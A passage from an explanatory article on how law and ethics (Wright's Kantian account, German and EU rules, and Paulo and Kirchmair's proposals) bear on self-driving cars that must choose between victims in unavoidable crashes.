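Wright leans towards AGM because it makes every change to the law explicit, whereas a non-monotonic system may keep two rules that appear to conflict and store the preference between them elsewhere. She notes that the two approaches are formally equivalent once AGM has an extra operator that Alchourrón later proposed, so her preference is based on how openly each represents the law. AGM does not decide the Swerve case either, because it needs a ranking of which rules to give up first.

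### Duties of right and public authority

Wright argues that the state should supply such rankings, and that machines should follow what Kant called duties of right. Others may enforce these duties, unlike duties of virtue, such as the duty to act from good motives. Kant considered an action right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law (6:230). Duties of right concern only outward conduct, so a machine with no motives can fulfil them. Someone who honours a contract purely for fear of being sued has likewise done what the duty requires.

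Wright then explains why legislators and courts should define these duties. Reasonable people disagree about where one person's rights end and another's begin, and Kant did not think reason alone could settle every such dispute. Since people are moral equals, nobody has natural authority to impose their answer on others. Kant concluded that people must form a state whose laws everyone could consent to, and let it settle their disputes (6:312). Under what Wright calls the priority of right, the state's decisions then take precedence over private moral opinion, even that of someone who reasonably thinks the law is mistaken.

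Kant rejected a constitution that would establish a caste system because not everyone could consent to it, and Wright holds that laws which clearly violate equality do not bind. A machine that follows the priority of right would therefore ignore such a law. It would still obey a legitimate law that nobody was likely to enforce, whereas a machine built only to avoid penalties might not.

Wright uses this account to explain Footbridge. The law already gives the large man a right not to be forced to die for others. The duty to help the five is only ethical, so his right comes first. Even if he had an ethical duty to jump, pushing him would not make him fulfil it, because people do not act ethically when they are forced. The same applies to a robot on the bridge. A manufacturer that programmed it to push the man would be liable for battery and perhaps murder. Unlike the accounts based on using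 people, this explanation does not depend on whether the man's body stops the trolley.

In Foot's Driver case, both duties are legal ones. To show this, Wright imagines that nobody is on the side track. A driver who stayed on course and killed five people would then breach the duty to drive with reasonable care, so the driver has some legal duty towards the five. The law has not settled how far this duty extends when one person is on the side track. The maker of a self-driving vehicle is in the same position. If the vehicle turns, the maker may be liable for intentionally killing the one, and a defence of necessity would probably fail. If it stays on course, the families of the five can argue that the design was defective, because a reasonable alternative would have killed fewer people.

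Until a legislature or court decides, Wright proposes that a machine should:

1. Work out which legal duties apply and whether they really conflict.
2. Construct the consistent sets of rules that would remove the conflict, stating the exceptions each one requires.
3. Choose between the sets by a principle of justice, if one applies.
4. Otherwise choose by a fallback ethical principle, such as harm minimisation.

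She thinks the trolley should turn in Driver on these grounds. But she concedes that minimising rights violations is contestable as a principle of justice, because the one person on the side track is wronged either way.

Her account gives a less definite answer in Microcar. If different companies made the two cars, the maker of the small car has a clear duty not to kill its passenger and no obvious legal duty to rescue pedestrians from another company's car, so it should not redirect the small car. If one company made both, it may also owe the five a legal duty, because its own product is about to kill them, and the case starts to resemble Driver. Wright would probably reply that the passenger's right not to be sacrificed is already settled, but the company would still need to show that its duty to the five doesn't qualify that right.

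### Five people on a highway

*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* illustrates the role of public law with an accident on an American interstate highway, where crossing on foot is generally illegal. Five people are crossing, and a self-driving car cannot brake in time. It can continue and kill them, or swerve and kill a motorcyclist in the next lane. Wright assumes that manufacturers will program their cars to minimise what they have to pay.

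Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays for every death regardless of fault, so hitting the motorcyclist is cheaper. Under contributory negligence, people who were at fault cannot recover damages, so the manufacturer owes nothing for the five and the car continues. Wright considers both rules legitimate in the states that adopt them.

Many American states instead use comparative negligence, which in its pure form reduces a victim's damages by their share of the fault. The table adds this rule, where D is the compensation for one death.

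| Liability rule | Cost of hitting the five | Cost of hitting the motorcyclist | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 5D | D | Swerve |
| Contributory negligence | 0 | D | Continue |
| Comparative negligence, the five 60% at fault | 2D | D | Swerve |
| Comparative negligence, the five 90% at fault | 0.5D | D | Continue |

If each of the five is at fault to the degree f, the two outcomes are weighted equally when 5(1 − f) = 1, so the car's choice changes at f = 80 per cent. That figure follows from the weight given to a death and the size of the group. No legislature chose it as the point at which a car should spare a motorcyclist.

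The example therefore fits Wright's theory badly. A legislature that adopts a negligence rule decides who pays after an accident, and may never have considered whom a car should hit. Compensation for a death also often depends on the victim's lost earnings, so a manufacturer that minimised its costs would have a reason to steer cars towards poorer people. Wright objects to that kind of discrimination when it comes from a popular vote. She later distinguishes a machine that respects public law from one that merely minimises liability. This suggests a better version of the example, in which the state decides directly what the car must do and sets liability to match.

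### Whether the law may decide either way

Wright says it does not matter how the law resolves a true conflict between legal duties, as long as it does so with due process. One can object that this makes a person's life depend on an arbitrary choice, since a motorcyclist might survive in one state and die in another because the two legislatures voted differently.

Under her theory, a law must have a rational basis, because nobody can consent to a law without one, and it must respect equality. It therefore could not require cars to spare rich people or to hit whoever has the longer surname. But rules that favour swerving, staying in the lane or tossing a coin could all pass both tests.

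A defender could compare the choice with the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Either side would do, but everyone has to follow the same rule. The comparison is incomplete, because nobody is worse off when a country chooses the left, whereas a rule for crashes changes who dies. The people a law disadvantages can still have had a fair say in it, which they could not have if each manufacturer made its own rule in private. This supports obeying the law while people argue about changing it, but does not show that the law is correct. Wright herself thinks that the driver ethically should turn the trolley.

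It is harder to say how much a legitimate legislature may permit. Suppose it passed a law that let rescuers push people off bridges whenever this would save more lives. The law would apply to everyone equally and have a rational basis. The priority of right explains why a private person may not push the man while the law protects him, but not why he may not be pushed once that protection is removed. Wright would need to argue that such a law violates the man's innate right to freedom. If she can, that right is the main reason not to push the man in Footbridge, and the authority of public law adds less than her account suggests.

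### Necessity as an excuse

Kant thought that a shipwrecked man who pushes another off a plank to save himself does wrong, although courts cannot punish him (6:235–236). Unlike someone killed in self-defence, the victim was not attacking anyone's freedom. Kant argued that a law against the act would have no effect on a man in that position, because a court might sentence him to death later, but he is certain to drown if he lets go now. Since Kant still considered the act wrong, Wright infers that he would reject the "choice of evils" defence in American criminal law, which can justify a harmful act that prevents a greater harm.

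Kant's reason for not punishing the shipwrecked man does not apply to a car's manufacturer. Its engineers are in no danger when they write the software, and the threat of a fine or a recall can influence them. A human driver who panics and swerves onto the pavement might deserve leniency, but a company that planned the same manoeuvre months earlier has no comparable excuse.

German criminal lawyers discussed similar cases long before self-driving cars. In 1915 Josef Kohler imagined a driver who could not stop and could only choose whom to hit. In 1951 Hans Welzel described a railway official who diverts a runaway goods wagon from a crowded passenger train onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Each thought the person in his case should not be punished. The legal scholar Lando Kirchmair, Paulo's co-author, warns against treating their answers as instructions for programmers. Kohler and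 Welzel were judging an individual after an emergency, whereas a legislature has to decide beforehand what thousands of cars will do.

### The ruling on hijacked aircraft

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has considered whether the state may plan to kill some innocent people to save others. Section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act authorised the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone was going to use it to kill people. In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the Court held that this violated the right to life together with the guarantee of human dignity, insofar as it affected innocent people on board. The Court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), adds that the federal parliament had no power to pass the provision, so it was void altogether, even for an aircraft carrying only attackers.

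The Court reasoned that the passengers and crew are victims who need the state's protection. If the state killed them to save people on the ground, it would treat them as mere objects of a rescue operation. The Court rejected the argument that passengers accept this risk by boarding an aircraft. It also held that the passengers' lives remain protected even if they are likely to die soon anyway. The state has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but only by means that respect the dignity of the people on board. Lepsius, a German legal scholar, summarises the ruling as a ban on deliberately causing the deaths of innocent people by shooting down the plane.

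This language resembles the Formula of Humanity, but the Court's idea of treating someone as an object is broader than the tests for using a person as a means. On Thomson's causal test, the passengers are not means to saving anyone, because shooting down an empty aircraft would protect the people on the ground just as well. The passenger in the Microcar case is in a similar position. The ruling therefore supports Paulo and Kirchmair's verdict on Microcar more directly than the philosophical tests do, if a court would treat a manufacturer's software like an order from the state.

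The Swerve case differs from the aircraft case in two ways. In shooting down the aircraft, the state would kill the passengers to stop somebody else from killing the people on the ground, whereas in the Swerve case the car itself is the danger whichever way it goes. This makes the swerve easier to justify. The second difference makes it harder to justify, because the aircraft's passengers would probably die whatever the state did, but the one person in the next lane is safe unless the car turns.

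### The German Ethics Commission

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the German transport minister had appointed the year before, had to apply these ideas to cars. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Constitutional Court, was its chair. Its report contains 20 rules, three of which deal directly with unavoidable accidents:

- Rule 7 puts human life above damage to animals and property.
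- Rule 8 says that a true dilemma between one life and another depends on the actual situation, so nobody can standardise the decision or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question.
- Rule 9 strictly prohibits distinctions based on personal features, such as age, sex, and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another.

In its explanation of Rule 8, the commission says that a human driver acts unlawfully by killing one person to save several others, but is not necessarily culpable. Like Kirchmair, it denies that such a judgement about one driver can become a general rule for software.

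The next two sentences of Rule 9 are hard to reconcile with the ban on offsetting. The first states that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", which seems to permit a car to count victims. The second prohibits those who take part in creating the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who do not, which protects a pedestrian on the pavement in much the same way as Hübner and White's constraint.

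The commission's members could not agree on a single explanation. Their report cites the aircraft ruling for the principle that sacrificing innocent people degrades them to mere instruments. It then notes that programmers do not know who the victims will be, and that if the programming reduces everyone's risk equally, it was also in the interests of those it later kills, as in Gogoll and Müller's argument. The commission does not conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several others, and it says that nobody has a duty to give up their life for others. Yet it allows that minimising the number of victims may be permissible when several people are already in immediate danger, though it admits that its experts disagreed about this.

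A member of the commission defended the permission in the TUM interview *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. He argued that the state can identify the real people aboard a hijacked aircraft, whereas programmers adopt a general policy without knowing or classifying the victims.

This difference is smaller than it seems, because the Aviation Security Act was also a general policy, and parliament passed it without knowing who would be on board. The cases differ more in how the policy is applied. A minister would have had to order the deaths of particular passengers, while a car carries out its instructions without any new human decision. Frick would say that applying the policy still needs its own justification, while Francis and Karhu doubt that it does. The commission's argument also depends on the programming reducing everyone's risk equally, which is unlikely for someone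 who never travels by car.

### The German Act of 2021

Germany's 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving turned some of these rules into law. As Hölzer summarises it, a car with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements:

- Its design serves to avoid and reduce harm.
- If harm to different legal interests is unavoidable, it takes account of their importance and gives human life the highest priority.
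- If harm to human life is unavoidable, it does not weigh lives further by personal characteristics.

A 2022 decree added what lawyers call the Mercedes rule, after a company representative said its cars would put their occupants first. Under this rule, if a car can protect its occupants only by endangering other people's lives, it must not give those people less protection than the occupants.

The Act left out both halves of the commission's compromise about numbers. It contains no general ban on offsetting victims and no duty to save the larger group, and it does not repeat the rule against sacrificing uninvolved people. A manufacturer could therefore program a car either to swerve or to stay in its lane in the Swerve case and claim to have complied, although the first requirement somewhat supports swerving. Most German legal scholars would object to swerving on constitutional grounds because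 they interpret the guarantee of dignity as a strict ban on offsetting lives.

Kirchmair thinks the state should not leave this decision to companies. He starts from Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life and requires states to take reasonable steps against deadly risks. A state has to justify some deaths whatever it does about the Swerve case. If it forbids cars from saving the larger group, it lets more people die. If it requires them to save the larger group, it shares responsibility for the deaths in the smaller one. If it makes no rule, it leaves the decision to private companies.

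He argues that Article 2 neither prohibits nor prescribes minimising deaths, but that the duty to protect life may favour it. He gives several reasons to treat cars differently from the hijacked aircraft. Crashes usually involve comparing probabilities of harm, whereas shooting down an aircraft means deliberately killing everyone on board. Road users also share a common danger and could agree on a policy before knowing which group they would be in. He cites the Finogenov case, in which the European Court of Human Rights considered Russian forces' use of gas against hostage-takers in a Moscow theatre. The Court held that the decision to use the gas did not violate the right to life, although the gas also endangered the hostages, because they had a real chance of survival.

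As Kirchmair admits, the gas was also meant to save the hostages, whereas a swerve does nothing for the person it kills. His argument from probability also has a limit. He suggests that the duty to protect life may favour the larger group even when someone in the smaller group is almost certain to die. In that case there is almost no difference between a risk and a planned killing, so he has to rely on the claim that road users share a common danger. That claim is weaker when one of the six people is a pedestrian on the pavement than when all six are motorists.

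Kirchmair points out that neither the Austrian constitution nor the Convention explicitly guarantees dignity, as Germany's constitution does. Iris Eisenberger, a legal scholar in Austria, nevertheless argues that programming a car to kill the fewest people would violate fundamental rights there too, though others disagree.

### The European Union and other countries

A group of experts appointed by the European Commission published a report on the ethics of self-driving cars in September 2020. The group declined to give a concrete solution for every dilemma, partly because a car that normally minimises risk may have difficulty detecting when it enters a dilemma and needs a different rule. The group also wanted the public to help find solutions.

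The European Union's technical rules for fully automated vehicles followed in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. A car must detect the risk of a collision and brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and minimise risks to its occupants and other road users. Like German law, the regulation forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics or giving people outside the car less protection than those inside. The car's strategy should also take account of how vulnerable the road users are. Kirchmair notes that whether the instruction to minimise risks requires a car to steer towards a smaller group depends on how one interprets it.

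The table applies the official texts to the cases from earlier sections. The entries are interpretations, and no court has ruled on them.

| Case | Ethics Commission (2017) | German Act and decree | EU Regulation 2022/1426 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve, all six being motorists | Swerving may be justifiable, but the members disagreed | No rule on numbers | Depends on what minimising risks means |
| Five motorists in the lane, one pedestrian on the pavement | Keep the lane | No rule on numbers | Depends on what minimising risks means |
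| Tunnel Problem | Hit the wall, if the child counts as uninvolved | The child must get at least as much protection as the passenger | The child must get at least as much protection as the passenger |
| Helmeted rider | No clear rule, since a helmet is not a listed personal feature | No clear rule | Vulnerability may count in favour of the rider without a helmet |

The clause on vulnerability is sensible, and lawmakers probably wrote it with pedestrians and cyclists in mind. But in the helmet case, the rider without a helmet is more vulnerable, so the clause could lead a car to aim at the rider who took more care, which Gurney considers unfair.

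More recent laws have not filled the gap. Kasap found in 2025 that the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act does not address what an AI system should do when an accident is inevitable. In December 2025, Hölzer still described the German requirements in the terms of the 2021 Act. UN Regulation 157 sets conditions for evasive manoeuvres. It covers systems with a human driver ready to take over, but Hölzer argues that the difference from driverless systems hardly matters in the last moments before a collision.

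The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A fleet could meet this standard whether its cars swerved or stayed in their lanes, so the standard does not settle the Swerve case. In 2025, China barred carmakers from advertising driver assistance features as "smart" or "autonomous" driving. Hölzer reports that a fatal accident prompted the ban. The ban may stop drivers from trusting these systems too much, but it does not concern the choice between victims. Kirchmair found no federal or state rule on such choices in the United States. Arizona, for example, requires a car to reach a "minimal risk condition" if its automated system fails, which means reducing the risk of a crash when the car cannot complete its trip.

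### Paulo and Kirchmair's recommendations

Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, end with advice for policymakers who want to fill this gap. Hölzer lists the rules they propose:

- Reduce risk, which they call the overarching principle.
- Give people priority.
- Disregard personal characteristics.
- Save the greatest number.
- Respect traffic rules.
- Limit active interference and deliberate killing as much as possible.

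Paulo and Kirchmair combine moral theory with public opinion, using a method from Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane called collective reflective equilibrium in practice. A policy has more support the better it matches both the public's considered preferences and established moral theories. If the result is unclear, they use human rights as a tie-breaker.

They use age as an example. Moral Machine respondents favoured the young, but 61.1 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants preferred equal treatment. Moral theories also disagree. Kantian ethics forbids distinguishing by age, while utilitarians may favour people with more years to live. The human right to non-discrimination then settles the disagreement, so the car should ignore age.

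This gives public opinion a larger role than Wright allows, though Paulo and Kirchmair do not want the law to simply copy survey results. Hölzer doubts that the tie-breaker adds much. The right to non-discrimination may only repeat a conclusion that moral theory already reached. It may also exclude some policies without choosing among those that remain. In the Swerve case, people on both sides can appeal to the right to life.

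Paulo and Kirchmair insist that regulation "needs to talk to code", because machines need more precise instructions than people do. They want rules that constrain companies but leave engineers room to find good technical solutions. The rules should account for place, time, responsibility, the available options and their probabilities, and give guidance on how to balance them. Hölzer agrees with these aims but observes that Paulo and Kirchmair's book says little about how to achieve them. He also points out that their emphasis on probability fits poorly with their earlier defence of trolley cases, in which they set probabilities aside.

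Paulo and Kirchmair's own rules still need guidance for cases where they conflict. In the Swerve case, the rule to save the greatest number favours swerving, while the rule to limit active interference favours staying in the lane. Paulo and Kirchmair conclude that the car may swerve, but Hölzer thinks braking without swerving follows the same list best. If a legislature enacted the list as it stands, a manufacturer could defend either manoeuvre by citing one of the rules. To prevent this, legislators would have to state which rule gives way, and how certain the car must be before it does.
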